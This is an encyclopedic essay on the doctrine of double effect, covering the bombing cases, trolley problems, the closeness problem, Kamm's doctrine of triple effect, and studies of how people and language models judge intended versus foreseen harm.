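# The doctrine of double effect applied to autonomous systems

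## What does the doctrine of double effect say?

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, although it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed it over several centuries, largely to settle hard cases about killing. It is now also used in debates about war, medicine and law. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* recounts that Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied on it in a 1997 US Supreme Court decision on assisted dying.

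### The two bombers

Discussions of the doctrine often start with two pilots. The terror bomber drops his bombs on civilians because he expects their deaths to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber drops his on a munitions factory, and he expects the raid to kill civilians nearby. In his 1980 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett supposed that each pilot expects to kill ten thousand civilians, with equal probability, so any moral difference has to come from what the pilots intend. Defenders of the doctrine hold that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, provided the factory is important enough.

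The example has a historical basis. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, recalls that in June 1940 British orders still required crews to identify and aim at particular targets. By November, Bomber Command had instructions to target city centres, with residential districts as the aiming points.

Both pilots in the example know that civilians will die, and neither wants the deaths for their own sake. To explain how their intentions differ, Bennett uses Elizabeth Anscombe's view that a person's intentions depend on which of his beliefs explain what he does. The terror bomber flies because he believes civilians will die, while the tactical bomber has the same belief but it gives him no reason to fly.

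Bennett turns this into the question of whether each pilot would have been less likely to carry out the raid if he had believed it would kill no civilians. The pilot must imagine that the deaths and their effects do not occur, but keep his other expectations the same. The terror bomber must then imagine that enemy morale holds, so he answers yes. The factory's destruction does not result from anyone's death, so the tactical bomber can still expect it and answers no.

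Bennett thought this difference was real but morally unimportant, since each pilot would accept the deaths rather than cancel his raid, and each would gladly get his result without them. Di Nucci doubts that people even have the intuition that the two bombers differ morally. He tested for it experimentally and reports that he found no evidence of it, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the verdict on the two bombers as widely affirmed. The two cases therefore illustrate the doctrine well but are weak evidence that it is true.

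### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Histories of the doctrine usually begin with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and the article in his *Summa Theologiae* titled *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Augustine had denied that a private person may kill to save himself, but Aquinas allows it under certain conditions. "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects," he writes, and the agent can intend only one of them while the other is "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, not to cause the attacker's death. He acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs, and he may not intend to kill. Aquinas makes an exception for people with public authority, such as soldiers, who may intend to kill an enemy for the common good.

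Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas's account of self-defence already contains the doctrine of double effect. *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (Mangan, 1949) reviews the dispute, which depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". If he used the verb only for a person's ultimate goal, then people defending themselves may kill as a means to safety, which the later doctrine forbids. Vicente Alonso argued for that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan, a Jesuit, replied that Aquinas elsewhere counts intermediate goals as intended too, and he judged the traditional reading more reasonable. On either reading, the general principle came later. Mangan found that theologians of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries applied it to one kind of case at a time, and he dated the modern treatment to a textbook that the Jesuit J. P. Gury first published in 1850. *The Principle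 of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) likewise describes a principle that grew gradually out of reflection on particular acts.

Mangan's own wording is one of the two traditional formulations that the Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces. A person may perform an action that he expects to have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action must be good in itself, or at least morally indifferent. Attacking a munitions factory in a justified war passes. The terror bomber's case depends on how one describes his act: "dropping a bomb" may pass, while "bombing civilians" has already failed.

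2. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The tactical bomber intends to destroy the factory and so weaken the enemy. The terror bomber also intends to weaken the enemy, but he intends the deaths as his way of doing it, and he fails.

3. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad effect. This is the means condition. The terror bomber fails it plainly, because the fear he wants comes from the deaths. The tactical bomber passes, because the deaths contribute nothing to the loss of the factory. The order that matters is the order of causes. If the bombs killed people in the next street a second before the factory collapsed, he would still pass.

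4. There must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect. On this proportionality condition the two pilots stand level if their raids do equal good, since the deaths are equal. The tactical bomber can certainly fail it. A factory that made parade uniforms would not justify ten thousand deaths.

The second and third conditions overlap. When Mangan applies the second to Aquinas, he takes it to concern the agent's ultimate end. On that narrow reading, the terror bomber satisfies it because his ultimate end is victory, so the third condition, on means, must exclude him. If "intend" covers means as well as ends, he fails both conditions. On either reading, the doctrine needs a way to distinguish a means from a side effect closely tied to it. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

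Later writers add a minimization requirement, under which the agent must look for less harmful options and try to reduce the harm he foresees. For example, a tactical bomber who could destroy the factory equally well on a Sunday, when the neighbouring school is empty, may not bomb it on a Monday. Part of this requirement was already in the tradition. Aquinas limits the defender to necessary force, and the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* says that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer went further and asked agents to accept some risk or loss themselves to spare others.

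The doctrine also has a stricter and a weaker version. The traditional Catholic version absolutely prohibits the gravest kind of intended harm, so no benefit could justify killing an innocent person as a means. The secular version can permit such harm, but requires a stronger justification for it than for the same harm as a side effect. For example, if saving five lives justifies causing one death as a side effect, it might take saving fifty or five thousand to justify causing one death as a means.

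In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) raised a serious difficulty for the absolute version. Suppose an unborn child will die whatever anyone does, and the mother will die too unless a surgeon kills the child. The absolute ban on intended harm still forbids the operation. Foot thought most reasonable people would reject that result. The secular version can avoid it because it allows circumstances to outweigh the objection to intended harm.

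### The switch and the footbridge

The same essay introduced the example that became the trolley problem. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one track, where it would kill five workmen, to another, where it would kill one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a riot and save five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. She thought most people would let the driver steer toward the one man but would be appalled at the judge. The doctrine explains the difference by whether the death is needed to save the five. The judge needs the innocent man to die, whereas the driver would still save the five if the man on the track escaped.

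Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, supplied the two versions that most people now know. In one, a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. In the other, someone on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she asked about the footbridge case said the push would be wrong. Here too the doctrine distinguishes the cases, because the heavy man's body would stop the trolley, while hitting the workman on the side track would do nothing to save the five.

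Neither philosopher, however, accepted the doctrine as the explanation. Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect, and the numbers are the same as for the tram, yet making the gas seems wrong. She concluded that the duty to avoid injuring people, which is stricter than the duty to help them, explains more than intention does. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the hospital would be injuring one patient to help others.

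Thomson replied that this is also incomplete, since the bystander may throw the switch even though he would injure nobody by doing nothing. She appealed to rights. The bystander redirects an existing threat, and turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does. She later changed her mind and argued that the bystander should not throw the switch. The trolley cases therefore fit the doctrine but do not establish it. The doctrine also does not guarantee that throwing the switch is permissible, since it requires more than that the death be a side effect.

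### Three misreadings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three common mistakes about the doctrine. One is to think that a harm is excusable as long as nobody intended it. Proportionality and minimization still apply to every foreseen side effect. In Foot's counterexample, merchants knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil to make money, and their customers' deaths are not part of the plan. The doctrine does not imply that they are innocent of murder, because earning a living does not come close to justifying the deaths. Similarly, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine just because she intends only to relieve the pain.

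Another mistake is to equate the doctrine with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. An agent can aim at a death that he merely allows, and can cause a death at which he does not aim. Bennett put the point sharply by asking whether anyone would say that the tactical bomber, who drops bombs right onto people, only allows them to die. Examples from Foot and Bennett fill all four combinations:

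| | The agent aims at the death | The agent only foresees the death |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes it | The terror bomber kills civilians to lower morale | The tram driver steers onto the track with one man |
| The agent allows it | Someone refuses food to a beggar because researchers need bodies | A doctor gives a scarce drug to five patients and lets a sixth die |

The doctrine distinguishes between the columns of this table. Foot's proposal is closer to a distinction between the rows, though she also counted the starved beggar as a victim of injury.

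The last mistake is to think that using harm as a means is always wrong. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and a dentist may probe a tooth until it hurts to find the damage. Both cause harm as a means, and both may regret it. Someone can want a harm for the sake of something good and still have a decent attitude toward the person who suffers it. The doctrine is about what people with good aims may do to achieve them, which is why the size of the benefit and the search for gentler methods matter so much.

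### Why autonomous systems are a hard case

An autonomous system is a machine that selects its own actions without a person choosing each one. Examples include a drone that picks its own targets and a self-driving car that decides whether to brake or swerve. A drone that a pilot steers by remote control is not autonomous, however advanced it is.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives a shortened form of the doctrine for autonomous agents: they must not intend the harm or use it to achieve the benefit, and the benefit must be significantly greater than the harm. The paper contrasts this with act utilitarianism, the view that an agent must always choose the action with the best total outcome. A utilitarian program needs to forecast and score the outcome of each option. A program that follows the doctrine also needs some account of what the agent intends, because the doctrine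 can permit one raid and forbid another with the same forecast.

For a human pilot, that account lies in his reasons, and one can at least ask him Bennett's question. A targeting program may contain only a score for each option, which goes up if the factory is destroyed and down if civilians die. The engineers who wrote the program and the commander who launched it had their own reasons, which may have differed. The scores may explain why the program picked one option over another, but whether that explanation amounts to an intention is an open question, and the doctrine's verdict depends on the answer.

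## How is a means told apart from a side effect?

The means condition is useful only if we can tell which results are part of an agent's plan and which are side effects. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, you intend a result as an end if you choose your plan in order to bring it about, and as a means if you decide to bring it about for the sake of that end. You merely foresee any other result you expect. For example, if you drive to the shops for food, you intend to get the food. You merely foresee the wear on your tyres, because you did not go out in order to cause it.

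The tyres are an easy case because wearing them down doesn't help get the food. The rule gives stranger results when a harm is almost inseparable from something the agent needs.

### What the terror bomber needs

The terror bomber wants to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Bennett argued in his Tanner Lectures that this plan requires the civilians to be "as good as dead" and to seem dead until the war ends (summarised in Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993, *Quinn on Double Effect*). If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, the plan would have worked just as well. By Hills's rule, the bomber therefore intends the bombing and the appearance of death but only foresees the actual deaths.

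Bennett asked whether each pilot would still fly if the raid caused neither civilian deaths nor fear among the enemy. The terror bomber would not, which suggested that the deaths were his means. But he would refuse only because the fear was gone too. He would still fly if the raid could frighten the enemy without killing civilians.

This argument threatens the doctrine because it works for almost any killing, though it doesn't make terror bombing look any better. Someone who pushes a man off the footbridge needs a heavy body in front of the trolley, but doesn't need the man to die. Foot's judge needs the rioters to believe that the execution took place, so a convincing fake would do. Even a man who poisons his uncle for the inheritance needs only to have him declared dead. If all these deaths are side effects, the means condition forbids almost nothing and no longer separates the two bombers.

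Foot had noticed the difficulty in her 1967 essay. She imagined cavers whose fat companion gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while flood water rises behind him. They can save themselves only by blasting him out with dynamite, and in one version he would survive if they did nothing. They might say that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought this ridiculous, and she expected defenders of the doctrine to reject it but to have trouble saying where to draw the line. Fischer and colleagues raise the same problem about craniotomy, in which a surgeon crushes a fetus's skull. They open their paper with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

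Some defenders of the doctrine accept this kind of redescription in cases of self-defence. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a victim whose only protection against a lethal attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would allow that the victim can intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while foreseeing that the flames will kill him. But it is hard to see why the same reasoning would not also apply to the cavers.

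### Harms that are too close to the means

The traditional repair is to say that an agent also intends whatever is close enough to what he strictly intends. The cavers intend to blow a man to pieces, and that is so close to killing him that they intend his death too.

"Close" is hard to define. It can't mean that the deaths follow soon or with certainty, because the tactical bomber's victims may die just as soon and just as certainly. Bennett argued that every plausible definition fails.

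In *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, FitzPatrick (2006) defends an answer based on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A chess player's move may cause her opponent to sigh, but it constitutes checkmate, because nothing further has to happen for the game to be over. If an agent's means constitutes a harm, he intends that harm, but if it merely causes the harm, he may only foresee it. The cavers who blow up the man blocking their exit therefore intend his death, because being in small pieces is a way of being dead. The tactical bomber can still claim that he only foresees the neighbours' deaths, because the collapse of the factory causes them but does not constitute them.

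This test gives roughly the right answer in the footbridge case. The pusher needs the man's body to stop the trolley. A blow hard enough to do that is already a terrible injury, even if death comes a minute later as a further effect. The pusher therefore intends grave harm, though perhaps not death. That is enough if the doctrine covers grave injuries as well as killing.

The test works less well on another standard pair of cases. Catholic writers have traditionally held that a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, even though the fetus will die, but may not perform an abortion to save the mother's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two objections to this contrast. One is that the death looks like a side effect in both operations, and the other is that it looks like part of the means in both.

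Constitution can explain why craniotomy differs from hysterectomy, since crushing the skull is plausibly a way of killing the fetus. But if the surgeon removes the fetus whole and it dies because it cannot survive outside the womb, the removal causes the death, as the hysterectomy does, rather than constituting it. The test therefore sorts abortions by surgical method, which is not the distinction the doctrine's traditional defenders meant to draw.

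### Quinn's direct agency

The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed in 1989 to stop measuring closeness. On his version of the doctrine, what matters is whether the agent intends something for the victim that leads to the harm, whether or not he intends the harm itself.

In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement at least partly causes their harm. In indirect agency, he either intends no such involvement, or the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm. Quinn's version of the doctrine, like the secular version, can permit direct agency, but it requires a larger benefit than it does for indirect agency.

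Bennett's argument no longer helps the terror bomber. Even if he wants the civilians only to seem dead, he wants his bombs to fall on them, and that is what kills them. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians. Pushing the man off the footbridge counts as direct agency because the pusher needs him on the track, whereas the bystander at the switch has no use for the workman.

Quinn's test also seems to reproduce the traditional contrast between the operations. The surgeon who removes a cancerous womb would do the same if the patient were not pregnant. When a surgeon ends a pregnancy because the pregnancy itself endangers the mother, he saves her by acting on the fetus, whether he crushes its skull or removes it whole.

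However, Fischer and colleagues argue that the definition is too broad. In their example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but he would feel awkward with Sam sitting there. He lies to Sam that there is music at the coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear it. On the way, a drunk driver hits Sam's car and kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes and wronged him slightly by lying, and Sam died as a result. By Quinn's definition, this is direct agency in a death, although Jack never foresaw any harm.

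Fischer and colleagues also consider simply requiring that the agent foresee the harm. They then test a subtler reply, that the harm must come from exactly the aspect of the victim's involvement that helps the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, and Sam's presence on that particular road was incidental. This requirement clears Jack, but it also clears the terror bomber, who only needs the civilians to seem dead and could in principle achieve that with special effects. To block this result, Quinn would have to say that seeming dead and being dead are too closely connected to separate, and he had set out to avoid relying on that notion of closeness.

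Another objection concerns killings that defenders of the doctrine want to permit. They usually say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines that somebody else shoves the soldier onto the grenade. The person who shoves him surely intends the harm as a means, however good the goal. But the volunteer uses his own body in the same way, so he must intend his death too. The same argument applies to people who defend themselves with overwhelming, lethal force, since they stop the attacker by what they do to him. If these acts are permissible, it can't be because the deaths are side effects.

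Quinn gives a partial answer by applying the idea of direct agency only where the agent violates someone's rights, as Fischer and colleagues report. Without that limit, a commander who sends troops into battle in a just war would count as harming them directly. A volunteer does not violate his own rights, and a person attacking others has arguably lost the right not to be stopped by force. The limit would therefore separate the volunteer from the man someone shoves. But both acts involve the soldier's body in the plan in the same way, so they differ in whether rights are violated, not in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, which is close to what Thomson said about the trolley.

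### Knobe's chairman

All these repairs assume that we can establish what an agent intended and then judge the agent on that basis. Some psychological evidence suggests that people also reason in the opposite direction, from a moral judgment to a conclusion about what the agent intended.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. One group read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The programme goes ahead and the harm follows. A second group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the first group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of the second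 group said he had not helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story. A lieutenant orders a squad to take a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agents much more blame for the bad effects than praise for the good ones, with averages of 4.8 and 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The more praise or blame they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of later work, lists replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

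The doctrine may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many people might say that he intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who turns the trolley onto the workman to save five people did not. Yet the workman plays the same part in both plans. If people call the death intended after they have decided that the act is wrong, that label can't also explain why the act is wrong.

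Knobe's results do not quite show this. He asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", and people may use that word for anything a person does knowingly and without a good excuse. His later paper *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* defines a side effect by the agent's purpose, much as Hills does. The harm to the environment fits that definition whatever his subjects called it. A defender can therefore keep the distinction without relying on everyday speech to draw it. But the same caution would then apply to intuitions about what the terror bomber or the surgeon "really" intends, and the debate over closeness relies heavily on those intuitions.

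Language models, which learn from human writing, can show a similar asymmetry. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave models 80 stories like Knobe's and had them rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effect was. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further (fine-tuned) to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The table gives the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

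| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The difference for people was 3.15, but this is a rough comparison because it comes from an earlier study in which only 22 participants rated 20 of the stories. Fine-tuning increased the effect in every model, but only the two larger Gemma models exceeded the human figure.

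Raimondi and colleagues could also remove the effect by copying the pretrained model's internal state at one layer into the fine-tuned model and letting the fine-tuned model finish the calculation. With the best choice of layer, the difference fell to 0.00 in Llama 8B and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. They conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers. However, the swap also discards whatever fine-tuning changed in all earlier layers, so it is weaker evidence for a precise location than it may seem.

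The asymmetry matters for automating the doctrine with such a model. If a program uses the model to judge whether a harm was intended and then applies the means condition to that judgment, the badness of the harm may already have influenced it.

### Stories that vary the means

Knobe kept the structure of his stories fixed and changed whether the side effect was good or bad. An experiment on the doctrine has to keep the harm fixed and change whether it is a means or a side effect. Several researchers believe that people apply something like the doctrine unconsciously. Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, objects that these researchers have said surprisingly little about how the mind would tell a means from a side effect.

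*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) builds its stories from causal diagrams. In the "means" version, the action causes the harm, and the harm leads to the good result. In the "side effect" version, the action causes the harm and the good result separately. The stories also vary in whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to prevent someone else from acting. GPT-4 filled in the details. Of the 400 items, 100 people rated a selection for how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm.

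People rated the act as slightly less permissible, and the harm as slightly more intended, when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. Making the harm a means lowered the permissibility rating by an estimated 0.09, while making it avoidable lowered the rating by 0.24. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern, although they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating when asked about intention.

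Fränken and colleagues suggest that the variety of their stories may have weakened the effects. The closeness problem may be another reason. In one "means" story, an architect's renovation of a park temporarily deprives residents of it and disappoints them "as a means" to better facilities. But their disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities, so by Hills's rule the harm is a side effect. GPT-4 also had trouble with the distinction and could not reliably write both versions of a story in one go, so the researchers requested them separately.

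Recent studies often return to the switch and footbridge cases. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios. All five allowed the bystander to throw the switch, and GPT-5.5 wrote in its explanation that the lone worker is not "used as a means in the same direct way" as in other versions. The models disagreed on 21 scenarios, including footbridge cases. Madur took only three samples per setting, and he warns that the models have almost certainly seen the classic cases in training.

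Small changes in wording can also matter more than the structure of the case. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four phrasings on four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. When the prompt described the switch case in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the models answered yes in 94% to 100% of runs. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never approved of the push. GPT-4o-mini never approved when the prompt described the case and asked "Should I push?", but approved in 92% of runs when asked whether pushing was "morally permissible". The reasoning model o3-mini approved in 2% of runs when the prompt only named the scenario and in 71% when the prompt described it.

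Given these results, a model that gives the expected pair of answers may not be following the doctrine. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a similar weakness in four older models. Their ratings matched human ratings on 30 known moral scenarios but diverged when the wording changed slightly. For example, people thought it much worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same.

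A larger set of trolley problems helps only if it varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) uses 640 trolley problems, but varies the number and kind of people at risk instead. Its list of 16 reasons that models give includes saving the most lives and protecting the vulnerable, but has no entry for using someone as a means.

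The footbridge case also differs from the switch case in that it involves shoving a person. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the models' contrasting answers as learned from the way human cultures talk about personal force. If that is right, the contrast may have little to do with means and side effects. One way to check would be to put the heavy man on a trapdoor that the bystander can open with a switch. The man would still be the means of stopping the trolley, but nobody would have to push him.

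## Does the looping-track case break the doctrine?

In her 1985 paper, Thomson replaced the shove in the footbridge case with a switch that sends the trolley onto a looping track. A bystander who throws the switch saves five people, but only because the trolley then hits a man whose body stops it. Many people think this is permissible. If they are right, and if the bystander is using the man as a means, the doctrine wrongly forbids throwing the switch.

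### The extra bit of track

A trolley is heading towards a fork in the track. Five people stand on the straight branch, which the trolley will take unless it is turned, and one heavy man stands on the side branch. In the ordinary switch case the two branches never meet again, but in the loop case they curve round and join, so a trolley entering by either branch would come back along the other if nobody were in the way. Pruss (2022) points out in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa* that turning the trolley onto an empty side branch would achieve nothing, because it would go round and kill the five anyway. The heavy man is big enough to stop it before it reaches them.

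Thomson's version is symmetrical. If the trolley went straight, the bodies of the five, though thin, would together stop it before it reached the man. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, suggests stipulating that the trolley would run on harmlessly if the five were absent. The man is then in danger only if someone turns the trolley towards him.

Thomson admitted that some people feel more uneasy about the loop than about the ordinary switch. But the loop only adds track beyond the man, which the trolley never reaches, and she did not believe this could make a major moral difference. If the bystander may throw the switch without the extra track, he may also throw it with the extra track.

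However, the extra track means that the man's body is needed to stop the trolley from reaching the five. Thomson asked whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before he acted. He could in the ordinary switch case but not in the loop. Nor could a surgeon who plans to cut up a healthy visitor and give his organs to five patients, and everyone Thomson asked thought it would be wrong for the surgeon to do this. Bennett's question about the two bombers gives the same result. A bystander in the loop case who believed that the trolley would miss the man would have no reason to turn it, so he resembles the terror bomber.

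### Kamm's doctrine of triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm accepts that the bystander may turn the trolley, but denies that he intends to hit the man. In her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*, she argues that the usual contrast between intending a result and merely foreseeing it omits cases in which an agent acts *because* a result will occur, but not *in order to* make it occur. She calls the resulting principle the doctrine of triple effect.

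In Kamm's example, you want to give a party in order to have fun. You foresee a big mess and would not give the party if you had to clean up alone, but you expect your friends to feel indebted to you and help. You therefore give the party because they will help, but not in order to get their help. If you only wanted a clean house, you could skip the party. Liao contrasts this with a candidate for a country club's board who does aim to make her guests feel indebted, since she gives her party so that they will vote for her.

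Kamm finds the same structure in the loop:

| | The party | The loop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts in order to | have fun | keep the trolley from hitting the five from the front |
| The agent merely foresees | a mess | that the trolley will head towards the five from behind |
| The agent acts because | friends will feel indebted and clean up | the trolley will hit the man and stop |

Turning the trolley removes the original threat to the five, which is the bystander's primary reason for turning it. It also creates a new threat, because the trolley would loop back and hit the five, making the rescue pointless, if the man's body did not stop it. The collision is therefore only a secondary reason. It removes an objection to turning the trolley, just as the friends' help removes an objection to the party.

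If Kamm is right, Bennett's question is not a reliable test of intention. The host would cancel the party if nobody would help, but she does not give it in order to get help. Kamm instead uses three conditions from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As she interprets him, someone who intends a result looks for ways to achieve it, tries another way if one fails, and rejects other intentions that conflict with it.

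She argues that the bystander need not meet any of these conditions. He notices that the trolley will hit the man once it turns, but he does not look for ways to make this happen. If the trolley were going to jump over the man, the bystander need not be willing to give it an extra push so that it hit him. He could also turn the trolley and then try to pull the man off the track. If he failed, the collision would save the five, and if he succeeded, they would be no worse off than if he had not turned it.

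The doctrine of triple effect does not excuse pushing the man off the footbridge. The push helps the five only by putting a body in front of the trolley, so the collision can't be a secondary reason that supports some other purpose. The doctrine does not excuse the terror bomber either, since his raid helps him only through its effect on the civilians.

### Is "because" different from "in order to"?

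Kamm's treatment of the loop soon attracted discussion, including Otsuka's *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008) and Liao's paper. Liao grants that the distinction makes sense for the party but doubts that it fits the loop. At the party, having fun is a natural goal, and cleaning up is a separate matter. In the loop, "keeping the trolley from hitting the five from the front" is not a natural goal, because a trolley that comes from behind would kill them just as surely and might arrive sooner. The bystander wants the trolley not to hit the five at all, and he achieves this through its collision with the man.

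Kamm replies with a case in which the trolley turns onto the side track and stops on a button, which sends a wagon round the loop towards the five. The wagon then hits the one person and stops. The second threat involves a separate object, and Kamm thinks the case is morally the same as the loop. Liao answers that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion equally well. If the cases are alike, perhaps the wagon does not count as a new problem either.

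Liao also thinks Kamm's conditions for intention are too demanding. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass the nuts at a party, and you happen to notice that the tray contains a kind to which he is deathly allergic. You pass it, hoping he will eat one and die. You intended to kill him, even though you never looked for a way to do it and wouldn't try again if he didn't eat any. The bystander may likewise intend to hit the man even though he did not look for a way to do it and would not give the trolley an extra push.

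This example does not address Kamm's point about rescuing the man, but that point has its own problem. A successful rescue would let the trolley run on and kill the five. Anyone who turned the trolley to save them therefore has a strong reason to leave the man where he is, and it would be strange if turning it were permissible only if they were ready to undo their own plan.

Even if Kamm is right about what the bystander intends, it may not matter morally. Liao imagines inviting a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. You want to have a good time together, but you would not go if you expected to pay. You foresee that he will be so pleased by the invitation that he will insist on paying. By Kamm's standard, you do not invite him in order to get a free dinner. But you still seem to be taking advantage of him, even if you resolve to reach for the bill and refuse his first offer.

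Kamm argues that the party guests have no such complaint, because they only clean up a mess they made. This reply may answer the charge about the party, although Liao thinks friends should not keep track of what they owe each other in this way. But it does not help with the loop case, where the man had nothing to do with the runaway trolley and gains nothing from the rescue.

The doctrine of triple effect may also permit something uncomfortably close to the footbridge push. Suppose the side branch is empty, but the switch that turns the trolley also opens a trapdoor and drops a man into its path. Kamm's whole defense of the original bystander applies to this one too. He turns the trolley to remove the threat from the front, he does nothing extra to hit the man, and he would not push him if the trapdoor jammed. If dropping the man is wrong, the difference between "because" and "in order to"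 does not explain why.

### How firm is the verdict on the loop?

The loop threatens the doctrine only if turning the trolley is permissible. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, asked visitors to a website about four train cases, one very similar to the loop. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, most from English-speaking countries. Each read several stories, but the main comparison used only the first, so that earlier stories could not influence the answers.

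| Agent | What the agent can do | Role of the one person | Judged it permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turn the train onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Shove a heavy man off a footbridge | Means | 11% |
| Ned | Turn the train onto a side track, where a heavy man will slow it | Means | 56% |
| Oscar | Turn the train onto a side track, where a heavy object behind a man will slow it | Side effect | 72% |

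The figures for Denise and Frank come from 2,646 people, and those for Ned and Oscar from 2,612. Ned's case differs a little from Thomson's. The man's body slows the train and gives the five time to escape, whereas in Thomson's case it stops the train.

Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, so neither physical contact nor the difference between redirecting a threat and creating one can explain the gap of 16 percentage points between them. Hauser and colleagues conclude that people use the principle of double effect. But the gap is much smaller than the 78 points between Denise and Frank, and about the same as the 17 points between Denise and Oscar, even though the death is a side effect in both Denise's and Oscar's cases. Other details of the stories can evidently shift people's answers just as much. One may be that Ned's story introduces the man as a "heavy object", which could make using him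 sound worse.

When people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8% gave different answers. The researchers later contacted people who had read only one story and had either rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's. They asked them to judge the other story, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33% accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. That figure probably overstates how common the pattern is, because the researchers had left out everyone whose first answer didn't fit it. Most who saw a difference could not explain it. Of the 23 people whose explanations the researchers could clearly classify, only three identified any factual difference between the stories.

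The 56% figure for Ned's case matters most for the argument against the doctrine. A counterexample is only as strong as people's confidence in its verdict, and 44% of people rejected the verdict in Ned's case.

People's verdicts on the loop also depend on which case they have just read. Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that people judge turning the trolley less permissible if they read the loop case after the footbridge case than if they read it after the ordinary switch (as summarised in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*). Thomson's paper introduces the loop directly after the switch, the order more favourable to her argument. Liao and colleagues conclude that the effect undermines the use of these intuitions as evidence.

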